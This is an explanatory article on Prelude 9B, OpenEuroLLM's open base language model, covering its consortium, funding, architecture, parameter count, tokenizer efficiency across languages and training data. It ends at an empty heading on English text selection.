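# Prelude 9B, the first open language model from OpenEuroLLM

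## What Prelude 9B is and who made it

Prelude 9B is a language model, a program that produces text by predicting it. It has about nine billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European research institutions, companies and computing centres, trained it from scratch on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy, and released it in early December 2026. The European Union paid part of the cost. In its announcement, *Prelude 9B*, the consortium offers the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute it, including commercially. The consortium released the training code, logs, test results, intermediate versions and most of the training data with the model, but was still preparing the data from the last phase of training.

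GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) gives 2 December as the date of the announcement, while Cornelißen (2026), in *Prelude 9B*, a report for the German site KIberblick, gives 3 December. The announcement itself is undated, so the exact day is uncertain. Cornelißen also warns that anyone expecting a European chat assistant will be disappointed. This is because of how developers build language models.

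### A model that continues text

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Prelude has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model on the longer text to pick the next one.

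The parameters determine those probabilities. Prelude has 9,094,607,872 of them, according to the model card that OpenEuroLLM published with the first checkpoints. Each takes up two bytes, so the model takes up about 18 gigabytes. Prelude is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. The common alternative, a mixture of experts, saves computation by sending each token through only a fraction of the network.

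Pre-training, the long first stage, sets the parameters, which start as more or less random numbers. The training software feeds the model real text and compares its predictions with the tokens that follow. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, which is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The text already contains the correct tokens, so nobody has to label it, and the method can therefore use a great deal of it. Prelude was trained on about 10 trillion tokens.

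A checkpoint is a copy of all the model's parameters at one point in training. The consortium saved one every 2,400 training steps, or roughly every 20 billion tokens. To illustrate their use, GeekRadar imagines a test on short Norwegian texts in which a later checkpoint makes fewer grammatical mistakes than an earlier one but gets more names wrong. A researcher with only the final model would see the wrong names but couldn't tell when in training those errors appeared.

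Prelude is a base model, meaning it has only been through pre-training. Companies that offer chatbots add a further stage, post-training, which usually includes instruction tuning, or training on requests paired with suitable answers. Post-training often also teaches the model to decline some requests.

If asked "What is the capital of France?", an assistant replies that it is Paris. A base model produces whatever tends to follow such a line in its training text. Because such questions often appear in quizzes and school worksheets, it may continue with more questions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" It may also give the answer, since many web pages do. The fact is probably stored in its parameters either way, but the model has not been trained to treat a question as a request.

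People who work with base models get round this by rephrasing the prompt as an unfinished sentence. For "The capital of France is", Paris is by far the most likely continuation. The consortium uses this sentence and three others, each adapted to 36 languages, to check that each checkpoint produces coherent text, which makes 144 completions. The fourth sentence is "Once upon a time", which is adapted by using each language's own fairy-tale opening. The model card describes the exercise as a smoke test, not a benchmark.

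According to the announcement, Prelude has no conversational ability or refusal behaviour. The consortium advises against deploying it as a chatbot without further training and safety measures, and promised a post-trained version within weeks.

### The consortium

Charles University in Prague lists the 20 partners in three groups.

| Kind of partner | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities and research organisations (11) | Charles University (Czechia, coordinator); ALT-EDIC (France); Eindhoven University of Technology (Netherlands); ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Fraunhofer IAIS, Research Center Jülich and University of Tübingen (Germany); AI Sweden (Sweden); University of Helsinki and University of Turku (Finland); University of Oslo (Norway) |
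| Companies (5) | AMD Silo AI (Finland, co-lead); Aleph Alpha Research and ellamind (Germany); LightOn (France); Prompsit Language Engineering (Spain) |
| Computing centres (4) | Barcelona Supercomputing Center (Spain); Cineca (Italy); CSC (Finland); SURF (Netherlands) |

Jan Hajič of Charles University's Faculty of Mathematics and Physics coordinates the project. AMD Silo AI, a Finnish AI company owned by the chip maker AMD, co-leads it; the company's co-founder Peter Sarlin held that role at the start. The technical lead is Sampo Pyysalo, who heads a language technology group at the University of Turku in Finland (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). The Czech news site Lupa.cz said in its headline that Czechs had led the development, which is true of the coordination but not of the technical work (Sedlák, *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*).

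The announcement credits the consortium as a whole and names no individual contributors, so this account of who did what relies on the partners' own descriptions. The research organisations seem to have done much of the scientific work. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*, the institute leads the evaluation of the models and studies scaling laws, which are rules for predicting from small models how large ones will turn out. AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that its language team translated high-quality English text into languages such as Swedish, Icelandic, Hungarian and Spanish to make up for the shortage of training text in them. The team then turned to post-training, in particular for long documents, instruction following and reasoning.

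There is less information about the companies. AMD Silo AI co-leads the project, and Gema Ramírez Sánchez of Prompsit, a language technology firm in Spain, led the writing of the project's communication plan.

In *OpenEuroLLM*, slides for a meeting in Poznań, Hajič (2025) listed the computing centres' contributions as technical expertise, a quick start on their systems and some computing time left from earlier projects. Hajič counted five centres, one more than the university's list. The fifth is presumably Research Center Jülich, which hosts the supercomputer Jupiter and which the university lists under research. Cineca, the Italian centre, runs the supercomputer Leonardo.

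Although these centres were partners, the project still had to apply for computing time, which is measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI training, working for one hour. Prelude's training ran on 1,024 of these chips at once, so each full day used 24,576 GPU-hours.

In May 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) reported a grant of 1.5 million GPU-hours on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, for experiments with small models that would guide the larger ones. Hajič's slides list another 3 million on Leonardo for May to November 2025. In December the project received over 10 million more, spread over LUMI, Leonardo, Jupiter and MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. That is enough to run 1,024 GPUs for about 400 days, but it must be shared among all the project's models. Three months later, Hajič still described finding enough computing for the final models as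 a significant challenge.

A grant from the Digital Europe Programme, a European Union fund for digital technology, covers part of the project's cost, and national bodies supply some of the rest. Výzkumné infrastruktury (2025), a Czech website on research infrastructure, reported that the Czech education ministry said at a press conference in Prague in March 2025 that it was ready to pay the national share. Hajič's slides give the co-funding rate as "25/50%", which seems to be the share a partner must find elsewhere, depending on its type of organisation. ELLIS Institute Tübingen puts the whole project at €37.4 million.

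OpenEuroLLM is easy to confuse with EuroLLM, a separate European effort with its own models. The two have worked together on training data.

### From the launch to the release

The OpenEuroLLM project began on 1 February 2025 and is due to run for 36 months. Its official schedule, *OELLM's Deliverables*, set 31 July 2026 for the "first models" and 31 January 2028 for the final ones.

Before Prelude, OpenEuroLLM trained smaller models. In August 2025 OpenEuroLLM (2025) and Open-sci, an open research community, released a family of reference models with between 0.13 and 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained the same designs on each of eight public datasets, using up to 1 trillion tokens, and tested every checkpoint, so that differences in the scores would reflect differences in the data. Models trained on a filtered version of Nemotron-CC, a large collection of mostly English web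 text, scored best throughout, followed by those trained on the DCLM collection. Both datasets are listed among Prelude's sources. Later in its first year, the project trained models with 2 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens to find out how much of each language to include in the training data.

Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens. By that measure, Prelude took about eleven times as much compute as one of those 2-billion-parameter models, and about fifty times as much as the largest of the August 2025 family. On 6 March 2026, OpenEuroLLM had said in *First year progress and next steps* (2026) that it was looking to release an 8-billion-parameter model "by next summer" and a larger one after that. Prelude is presumably the first of these, with a billion more parameters than planned. Five days later, AI Sweden was more cautious and expected the first models in the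 autumn.

Both forecasts were partly right. By 22 July 2026 the first checkpoints of Prelude were online, labelled "WIP Research Artifact" (WIP for work in progress), while training continued. According to the model card, they all predated the final phase of training and were meant for studying how training proceeds. The checkpoint used as an example in the card's instructions had been trained on about 1.05 trillion tokens, a tenth of the planned total. The place reserved for the final checkpoint was empty. The weights and tokenizer files that the schedule requires under "first models" were therefore public nine days before the deadline. The finished model followed in December, 22 months after the project began.

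### "Experimental" and "first official model"

The consortium calls Prelude the "first official model" in its announcement, but "our first experimental 9B dense base model" on the project's standing page for it, OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*. The July model card also uses the word "experimental", and the run is named "baby" in the training code.

The label "experimental" fits the project's method of testing decisions on smaller models before using scarce computing power on bigger ones. The consortium said the main purpose of the large grant it won in December 2025 was to prepare flagship models for all official EU languages, and a model with 32 billion parameters is already under way. These successors will probably be built on different choices. The label doesn't imply a small or careless effort, since Prelude 9B was trained on 10 trillion tokens, far more than most experiments use.

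The word "official" makes sense given how the project categorizes its models. *Communication, Dissemination and Exploitation Strategy* (Ramírez Sánchez, July 2025) divides the planned models into reference models for evaluation and comparison, pre-trained models with their intermediate checkpoints, and post-trained models that test whether the pre-trained ones are usable. The small models of 2025 belong to the first group. Prelude is the first model in the second group, so it can be called a first model even though the consortium had already released many.

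The word does not imply that the European Union endorses the model's output. The consortium's website carries a disclaimer that its contents are the consortium's sole responsibility and do not necessarily reflect the Union's opinion.

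## The network and the tokenizer

Prelude's network closely follows the layout of Qwen 3, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is OpenEuroLLM's own. The tokenizer's large vocabulary is the main reason Prelude has nine billion parameters rather than eight.

### One token's path through the network

If the prompt is "The capital of France is" and each word is one token, the model predicts the next token from its output at the last token, "is". That is therefore the token to trace through the network.

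Every entry in the vocabulary has a number, which the network uses to look up the entry's row in its input embedding table. Each row is a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector for "is" starts out the same in every sentence. The 36 layers that follow, which share one design but have separate parameters, add information about the sentence it appears in.

Each layer changes each token's vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use what earlier ones computed.

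For attention, the layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices, or tables of parameters, to get queries, keys and values. A query works roughly like a search term, a key like the label on a file, and a value like the file's contents. Prelude has 32 attention heads, which run separate searches in parallel. Each head multiplies the query of "is" number by number with the key of every token so far and adds up the products to get a score for each token. It divides the scores by the square root of 128, the number of entries in each query and key, and converts them into weights that add up to one. The weights grow exponentially with the scaled scores, so a token whose scaled score is 2 points higher gets about 7.4 times the weight. The head's result is the weighted average of the values. One head might carry over information from "France" and another from "capital". A fourth matrix then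 combines the 32 results into a single vector of 4,096 numbers.

No token can draw on later ones, because during training the network predicts every token of a text at once and could otherwise copy the tokens it is supposed to predict.

In the original form of attention, each head has its own keys and values. Prelude uses grouped-query attention, with 32 sets of queries but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. EuroLLM-9B, a model of similar size from the separate EuroLLM project, uses the same numbers. Martins, Alves and colleagues (2025) say in *EuroLLM-9B* that they chose this method because sharing makes the model faster to run while preserving its performance.

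Rotary position encoding (RoPE) adds information about word order, which the calculation so far lacks. The software treats the 128 numbers of each query and key as 64 pairs of coordinates, each marking a point on a plane, and rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the software compares a query with a key, their positions affect the score only through the difference between them. Position therefore has the same effect on the score for tokens at positions 10 and 7 as for tokens at positions 110 and 107.

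The pairs turn at different speeds. The fastest completes a circle about every six tokens, so it separates neighbouring words well, but its angles soon repeat. The slowest takes about 525,000 tokens. A setting called the base determines this range of speeds. According to OpenEuroLLM's model card, the base was 100,000 in the main training run; the version for texts of up to 256k tokens uses a much higher base.

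The layer rescales the vector with RMSNorm before each of its two steps. RMSNorm divides every number by the vector's root mean square, a measure of the numbers' typical size, and multiplies the result by a learned factor. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13) before that multiplication. Without this rescaling, the numbers could grow or shrink from layer to layer until training failed. Martins and colleagues chose RMSNorm because it is faster to compute than the older LayerNorm.

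Prelude also applies RMSNorm to the queries and keys, a technique called QK-norm. Very large queries and keys would produce very large scores, causing a head to put nearly all its weight on a single token. QK-norm makes training more stable by limiting the scores.

The feed-forward network, which holds most of the layer's parameters, uses the SwiGLU design. Two matrices each expand the vector from 4,096 numbers to 12,288. The software passes one of the two results through a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. For example, 3 becomes 2.86 and −3 becomes −0.14. It then multiplies this result number by number with the other, so the first controls how much of each number in the second passes through. A third matrix reduces the product back to 4,096 numbers. The case for SwiGLU is mostly empirical, and Martins and colleagues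 adopted it because earlier models that used it had done well on tests.

After the 36th layer and a last RMSNorm, the network compares the vector for "is" with each row of a second table, the output embedding table. This gives every entry in the vocabulary a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. If training has gone well, "Paris" gets a high probability.

Prelude's embeddings are untied, so it has separate tables for input and output rather than one shared table, as in some models. The second table adds over a billion parameters.

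### Counting the parameters

The dimensions determine the exact size of the model. In attention, the queries and the final combination each use a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The keys and values each use a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix, because each has 8 sets of 128 numbers. Normalisation uses two factors for each of the 4,096 numbers in the vector, plus 128 for the queries and 128 for the keys.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
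|---|---|---|
| Attention, per layer | 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 + 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 | 41,943,040 |
| Feed-forward network, per layer | 3 × 4,096 × 12,288 | 150,994,944 |
| Normalisation, per layer | 2 × 4,096 + 2 × 128 | 8,448 |
| All layers and the last norm | 36 × 192,946,432 + 4,096 | 6,946,075,648 |
| Two embedding tables | 2 × 262,272 × 4,096 | 2,148,532,224 |
| Total | | 9,094,607,872 |

The total parameter count exactly matches the figure on the model card. The two embedding tables hold about 24% of the parameters, more than all the attention matrices combined.

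The tables have 262,272 rows, but the tokenizer has only 262,145 entries. The other 127 rows are padding, which lets the software split the tables evenly between processors. The main vocabulary has 262,144 entries (2 to the power of 18) and would need no padding, but the tokenizer's designers placed one more entry just outside it, a filler token that brings short texts up to a common length.

The vocabulary is also why Prelude is larger than Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which has 151,936 vocabulary entries. With a vocabulary of that size, Prelude would have 8.19 billion parameters. This may be why the consortium's planned 8-billion-parameter model became a 9-billion-parameter one.

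Prelude takes only this layout from Alibaba's Qwen 3. The consortium trained the model from scratch, so none of its knowledge comes from Qwen 3, even though the same software can run both.

### Memory for the text so far

As Prelude generates text, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the software stores them in a key-value cache in memory instead of recomputing them at every step.

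For each token, the key-value cache stores 8 keys and 8 values per layer, each made of 128 numbers, or 2,048 numbers in all. At two bytes per number and 36 layers, each token takes up 147,456 bytes. A text of 4,096 tokens, the length used in most of the training, needs about 0.6 gigabytes. A text of 262,144 tokens, the extended version's maximum, needs about 39 gigabytes, twice as much as the model. If every attention head had its own keys and values, the cache at that length would be four times as large, about 155 gigabytes.

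OpenEuroLLM warns on the card for an instruction-tuned version of the model that texts near the maximum length require several GPUs because of the cache. The model and a full cache take up about 57 gigabytes, so one 80-gigabyte GPU might just handle a single text of that length, depending on how much working memory the software needs, but it could not handle two at once.

### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

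All these amounts are per token, so the total for a text depends on how many tokens the tokenizer splits it into. A vocabulary of whole words would give short sequences, but it could never include every name, inflected form and typing error. Single characters could represent any text, but would make the sequences very long. Prelude's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, a compromise that starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbours that occurs most often.

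Suppose the training text consists of "hand" five times, "hands" three times, "sand" four times and "man" twice. At first the vocabulary contains only the letters. The pair a + n occurs 14 times, more than any other, so "an" becomes a new entry. Next, an + d occurs 12 times and gives "and". Then h + and occurs 8 times and gives "hand". After these three merges, "hand" is one token, while "hands" (hand + s), "sand" (s + and) and "man" (m + an) are two each. The tokenizer can handle words that were not in the training text, such as "sands", which becomes s + and + s.

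The method uses no grammatical rules, but it often finds stems and endings because they are frequent. It also favours the language that dominates the training text, as OpenEuroLLM's figures show.

OpenEuroLLM built its first tokenizers in two sizes, usually called 256k and 128k, with 262,144 and 131,072 entries. It trained the smaller one on 173 gigabytes of text, of which 70% was English, 10% code and mathematics, and 20% text in 37 other languages. This took a little over three hours on 32 ordinary processors, so training a tokenizer takes almost no computation compared with training the model that uses it.

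If a character is too rare to have its own entry in the vocabulary, the tokenizer breaks it into bytes, the units in which computers store text. This byte fallback lets the tokenizer represent any text, though sometimes very inefficiently.

### Fertility, language by language

The usual measure of a tokenizer's efficiency is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. OpenEuroLLM tested its first tokenizers on 200 Wikipedia articles in each of 38 languages. The 256k version averaged 2.12 tokens per word and the 128k version 2.31. The 256k version had the lowest average of the nine tokenizers in the test and was the most efficient in 26 of the languages. The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS came next with 2.26. EuroLLM's averaged 2.27, and the tokenizer of Qwen 2.5, the predecessor of Qwen 3, averaged 2.83.

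Wikipedia articles differ from language to language, so this test is better for comparing tokenizers than for comparing languages. For comparing languages, OpenEuroLLM has published figures on FLORES-200, a collection of sentences translated into many languages. It published them with a second version of its tokenizer, developed in 2026. Prelude appears to use the first version, since only that one has the filler token outside the vocabulary.

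| Language | First version, 128k | First version, 256k (Prelude) | Tokens saved by 256k | Second version, 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.29 | 1.24 | 4% | 1.21 |
| Italian | 1.45 | 1.35 | 7% | 1.51 |
| German | 1.61 | 1.48 | 8% | 1.68 |
| Czech | 1.72 | 1.55 | 10% | 1.79 |
| Polish | 1.95 | 1.74 | 11% | 1.90 |
| Ukrainian | 2.42 | 2.16 | 11% | 2.13 |
| Greek | 2.63 | 2.24 | 15% | 2.12 |
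| Maltese | 2.59 | 2.34 | 10% | 2.22 |
| Finnish | 2.71 | 2.42 | 11% | 2.30 |
| Latvian | 3.18 | 3.01 | 5% | 1.94 |
| Georgian | 22.93 | 22.93 | 0% | 2.83 |

The Georgian figure is the result of a mistake. The first version's hand-written list of languages left out Georgian, so the tokenizer falls back on bytes for it. Each Georgian letter takes three bytes, so a word of seven or eight letters needs about 23 tokens. A window of 4,096 tokens has room for about 3,300 words of English but fewer than 180 of Georgian. The Wikipedia test could not reveal the problem because its 38 languages did not include Georgian.

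Latvian looks like a milder case. It needs 3.01 tokens per word, while Lithuanian, its closest living relative, needs 2.04. Grammar is unlikely to explain so large a gap, and the gap disappears in the second version. The likely cause is the first version's training text.

The tokenizer is also weak on code. Its first version has no entries for runs of spaces, which Python uses to mark structure, so an eight-space indent takes four to eight tokens. On Python code, it needs 28% more tokens than Meta's Llama 3.1 tokenizer.

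### What high fertility costs

Commercial services usually charge by the token, so a language with high fertility costs more to use. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, measured fertility on parallel texts. Across six widely used tokenizers, English averaged 1.23 tokens per word, Polish 2.25, Ukrainian 2.66, and Greek and Maltese about 3.1. Ovcharov concludes that the same content costs 2.2 times as much to process in Ukrainian as in English.

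That is probably somewhat too high, because it assumes that a text has the same number of words in both languages. Ukrainian has no articles, so it tends to need fewer. Finnish is more extreme, with a single word, "taloissani", for "in my houses". Counting tokens per word therefore exaggerates the gap between such languages and English, but is still a fair way to compare two tokenizers on the same language.

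That comparison supports the consortium's decision to adopt Qwen 3's layout but not its tokenizer. Ovcharov found that Qwen 3's tokenizer uses 5.73 tokens per word for Greek and 3.62 for Ukrainian, while Prelude's uses 2.24 and 2.16 on similar sentences. Qwen 3's tokenizer splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility", *vidpovidalnist*, into nine pieces, several of them single letters, while the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2 splits it into four (vid, povi, dal and nist).

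High fertility makes a model more expensive, but it is less clear whether it also makes the model worse at a language. Ovcharov compared the fertility of seven models with their scores on 347 questions about Ukrainian grammar and spelling. Models with lower fertility tended to do better, but with only seven models, the pattern could easily be chance. The models also differed in many ways besides their tokenizers.

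Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Beyond Text Compression*. They trained models that differed only in their tokenizer, at two sizes of roughly 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters, on mostly English text. The choice of tokenizer made no consistent difference on English tasks, but it made a large difference at both sizes after the models were trained further to translate between English and Czech, German, Russian and Chinese. When translating out of English, the small model with a multilingual vocabulary of 256,000 entries did better than some of the large models with English-centred tokenizers. That small model had an advantage, because its vocabulary increased its size to 566 million parameters.

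However, a larger vocabulary doesn't guarantee better performance. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026), whose title states its main finding, is based on *TokSuite*, a set of models with different tokenizers. On a Farsi reading test, the model that works on single bytes and the one with Gemma's very large vocabulary both got 34.8% of the answers right. Guessing would give 25%, so neither model was good at the task, and stronger models might show a difference.

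### A larger vocabulary or more layers

Choosing the 256k vocabulary over the 128k one added 131,072 rows to each embedding table, about 1.07 billion parameters in total, or 2.1 gigabytes of memory. The Wikipedia test suggests that the larger vocabulary encodes text in about 8% fewer tokens.

The larger vocabulary saves little computing time overall, because it produces fewer tokens but each takes more computation to predict. The input table adds almost no computation, since the software only looks up a row, but the network compares its vector with every row of the output table each time it predicts a token. With the larger vocabulary, a prediction involves about 8.0 billion parameters instead of 7.5 billion, or 7% more. Since there are 8% fewer tokens, computation per word falls by under 2%. Based on the FLORES figures, and leaving aside the part of attention that grows with the length of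 the text, it rises by about 3% for English and falls by about 9% for Greek.

The benefit is larger when the model reads a long document, because the software then needs output scores only for the last token. The cache for a given text also shrinks by the full 8%, and a fixed-length window holds about 9% more text. For English, which makes up most of Prelude's training data, all these gains are about half as large.

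EuroLLM-9B has a smaller vocabulary than Prelude but more layers. Martins and colleagues chose a vocabulary of 128,000 entries after experiments, to balance efficient tokenization against the size of the tables. EuroLLM-9B's two tables have 0.52 billion parameters each, half as many as Prelude's. Its layers have the same main dimensions as Prelude's, but there are 42 instead of 36. The six extra layers use roughly the billion parameters that the smaller tables save, so the total, 9.15 billion, is almost the same as Prelude's.

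Martins and colleagues found that EuroLLM's tokenizer was about as efficient for most languages as others with twice as many entries. OpenEuroLLM's Wikipedia test partly supports this finding. EuroLLM's tokenizer needed 2.27 tokens per word, fewer than the 2.35 needed by Gemma 3's, which has about 262,000 entries. Prelude's tokenizer, however, needs 7% fewer tokens than EuroLLM's. It is still unknown which tokenizer makes the better model, and comparing the two finished models can't show this, because Prelude was trained on different data and two and a half times as many tokens.

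The second version of OpenEuroLLM's tokenizer suggests that the choice of training text deserves as much attention as the number of entries. It also has 262,144 entries, but each of the 35 languages other than English had an equal share of its training text. It averages 1.79 tokens per word on FLORES-200, down from 2.43. Most of that improvement comes from Georgian. Excluding Georgian, the average fell from 1.85 to 1.76, a 5% reduction with no extra parameters. Some languages, including Czech, German, Italian and Polish, now need more tokens per word.

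Each row of Prelude's embedding tables belongs to a particular token, so switching to the second version of the tokenizer, which has a different vocabulary, would require new tables and further training. OpenEuroLLM intends to use the second version in its flagship models.

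## The training data and its languages

About 80% of Prelude's 10 trillion training tokens are English text, mathematics or computer code. The remaining 20% is text in the other languages OpenEuroLLM wants its models to cover. The consortium used existing datasets, so the quality of the data depends largely on how the creators of those datasets selected it.

### The nine sources

The announcement lists nine sources.

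| Source | Maker | Content |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | DataComp, a group of university and industry researchers | English web pages |
| Nemotron-CC | Nvidia, the chip maker | English web pages, some of them rewritten by a language model |
| FinePDFs | Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets | Text from PDF files in many languages |
| HPLT 3.0 | HPLT, a European research project | Web pages in almost 200 languages |
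| MultiSynt/MT | OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM | English web text translated by machine into 36 languages |
| Starcoder | BigCode, an open research project | Program code |
| Olmo-mix | Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit | Web pages, scientific papers, code and encyclopedia articles |
| MegaMath | LLM360, an open research group | Mathematical web pages and code |
| FineMath | Hugging Face | Web pages that explain mathematics |

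The quality of DCLM and Nemotron-CC comes mainly from strict selection. DCLM contains only the pages scored highest by a small program trained to recognise clear, explanatory writing. For Nemotron-CC, Nvidia combined several such programs and also used a language model to rewrite pages, for example as questions and answers. FinePDFs adds reports, papers and legal documents, which are mostly missing from collections of web pages.

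Several of these collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so the same page can appear in more than one of them. When Marin, another project that builds open models, removed duplicates across 152 open datasets, it eliminated one document in eight and about 8% of the tokens, according to *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026).

The list does not include MixtureVitae, a dataset that OpenEuroLLM helped to build from text under permissive terms. According to OpenEuroLLM (2026), it matches or outperforms less permissive collections such as DCLM and is particularly strong on mathematical and coding problems.

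The consortium keeps its breakdown of tokens by source and language in a separate data repository. The announcement gives only the 80/20 split, not the share of non-English text that is machine-translated. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Martins and colleagues, 2026) puts the collection of translated text at about 4.8 trillion tokens. That is more than twice the 2 trillion that Prelude's training used for all languages other than English, so translated text could have filled that entire part of the mix.

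The 80% includes data that isn't English, although the project's standing page for Prelude labels it all as English. If English made up 70%, as in the tokenizer's training text, Prelude was trained on about 7 trillion English tokens.

### 35 languages, 36 or 41

OpenEuroLLM counts 35 languages for Prelude in its announcement, 36 on its standing page, and 36 target languages under 41 codes in the model card.

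The 36 languages have 41 codes because, according to OpenEuroLLM's model card, some have separate codes for the language as a whole and for particular varieties. Latvian has three codes (Latvian, Standard Latvian and Latgalian), and Estonian, Albanian and Norwegian have two each. The five extra codes add little variety, since "Estonian" and "Standard Estonian" are practically the same thing. They probably exist because the sources label their text differently.

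The 36 target languages include English. They appear to be the 24 official languages of the European Union, three that are co-official in parts of Spain (Basque, Catalan and Galician) and nine from countries outside the Union (Albanian, Bosnian, Georgian, Icelandic, Macedonian, Norwegian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian). The announcement gives the total as 35, which is most likely the number of languages other than English.

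### Dividing two trillion tokens

If 2 trillion tokens were split evenly among 35 languages, each language would have about 57 billion, or 59 billion if there are only 34. Each would then make up about 0.6% of the training text. The training software processes 2,048 passages at every step, so an average language would supply about 12 of them, while English, mathematics and code together would supply more than 1,600.

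The same number of tokens contains more text in some languages than in others because fertility differs between languages. On the FLORES figures, 57 billion tokens are about 42 billion words of Italian or 24 billion words of Finnish, but only 2.5 billion words of Georgian, which the tokenizer has to break into bytes.

An even split would also be limited by how much text is available online in each language. HPLT 3.0 is the largest public multilingual collection of its kind, and Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) give its size for a sample of nine European languages in *HPLT 3.0*. The last column shows how many times training would have to go through all of a language's text to reach 57 billion tokens.

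| Language | Tokens in HPLT 3.0 (billions) | Passes needed for 57 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 658 | 0.09 |
| French | 584 | 0.10 |
| Czech | 126 | 0.45 |
| Ukrainian | 81 | 0.70 |
| Finnish | 73 | 0.78 |
| Norwegian | 52 | 1.1 |
| Catalan | 22 | 2.6 |
| Basque | 3.2 | 18 |
| Galician | 3.1 | 18 |

These counts use Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer, which produces somewhat more tokens than Prelude's for the same text, so the true number of passes would be slightly higher.

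Sampling each language in proportion to its text would avoid the repetition, but Spanish would then get over 200 times as many tokens as Galician. Developers usually choose something in between. Machine translation is another way to avoid repetition. MultiSynt/MT has on average about 133 billion tokens per language, roughly 40 times as many as HPLT 3.0 has for Basque. The smallest languages in the mix may therefore have far more translated text than native text.

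### From web crawl to clean text

HPLT 3.0 is the main collection of native web text for languages other than English on the consortium's list. Many of the people behind it also work on OpenEuroLLM, including OpenEuroLLM's coordinator, Jan Hajič, and its technical lead, Sampo Pyysalo. The raw material for HPLT 3.0 is about 7.2 petabytes of web archives. The Internet Archive, a digital library, supplied 3.3 petabytes from 2012 to 2020, and the rest comes from 57 Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2014 and 2025.

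Most of a web page's code is menus, scripts and layout, so the pipeline first extracts the running text with a program called Trafilatura. Oepen and colleagues tuned its settings for clean output, accepting that it would run more slowly and miss some text.

Next, a classifier called OpenLID-v2 identifies the language of each text. Beforehand, the software converts the text to lower case and removes digits and punctuation. Web pages often ignore the usual rules of spelling and punctuation, and the researchers found that this step made identification more reliable.

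The third step removes near-duplicates, such as a news agency report that a hundred sites have printed with small changes. Comparing every document with every other would take too long, so the pipeline uses MinHash, which reduces each document to a short list of numbers and finds copies by comparing the lists. The software cuts a document into short overlapping fragments and turns each into a number with a hash function, a formula whose results look random but are always the same for the same fragment. It keeps only the smallest number, then repeats the process with many other hash functions. For any one function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals the share of their combined fragments that appear in both. Two versions of a report that share 90% of their combined fragments will match on about 90 out of 100 numbers, while unrelated texts will match on almost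 none.

For most languages, the pipeline checks for duplicates across all the archives. For English, Russian and Chinese, which have too much text for that, it checks only within each crawl, so a page that stayed online for years can appear several times.

Finally, a program called Web Docs Scorer rates each document on signs of quality, including its length, odd characters and how much of it is in the language assigned to it. The published collection is sorted into levels from 5 to 10, so users can choose how strict to be. It contains about 30 trillion tokens, slightly over half of them English.

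Removing duplicates across archives made the text noticeably more varied. On average, 73% of the segments in each language are now unique, up from 52% in the previous version. Wikipedia had supplied at least a quarter of the documents in more than 20 languages, because each crawl contained the same articles, but now does so in only seven. However, removing duplicates also made advertising for betting and adult sites more prominent in some languages.

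Native or fluent speakers checked samples in 23 languages, averaging 348 documents per language. Pornography made up less than 2% of most samples, and the language label was usually right. The main exception among Prelude's languages was Bosnian, where between 66% and 75% of the documents were in another language, mostly Serbian. The two languages are so similar that confusing them may do a model little harm, but Prelude's training data probably contains much less Bosnian than the labels indicate.

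Leftover menus, cut-off sentences and similar flaws affected at most 3% of German documents, but about a third of Greek ones and nearly half of Croatian ones. However, the annotators didn't all apply the same standard. One Czech annotator called 34% of the texts unnatural, while another called only 1% unnatural.

Oepen and colleagues also tested HPLT 3.0 more directly, by training models on it and on three other collections: its predecessor, Hugging Face's FineWeb and Google's MADLAD-400. Each model had 2.15 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens in one language from one collection, with everything else fixed. On 26 tasks in seven languages, HPLT 3.0 beat its predecessor and FineWeb, but MADLAD-400 scored highest, although it is older and has only about a fifth as much non-English text. The researchers could not explain this and called for further study. The result weakens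 their claim that HPLT 3.0 leads to better models than comparable collections, at least for languages with enough text in both collections. A collection's size would matter more for Prelude, which needed far more than 100 billion tokens.

They had also planned to report results for Basque and Galician, but dropped both because scores did not rise steadily during training. The tasks may have been too hard for such small models.

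Filtering for the highest-rated documents did not produce a clearly better Spanish model than training on a random sample, although a model trained on the lowest-rated documents was clearly worse. Oepen and colleagues suggest that the highest-rated documents may be too similar to each other.

### Choosing the English text

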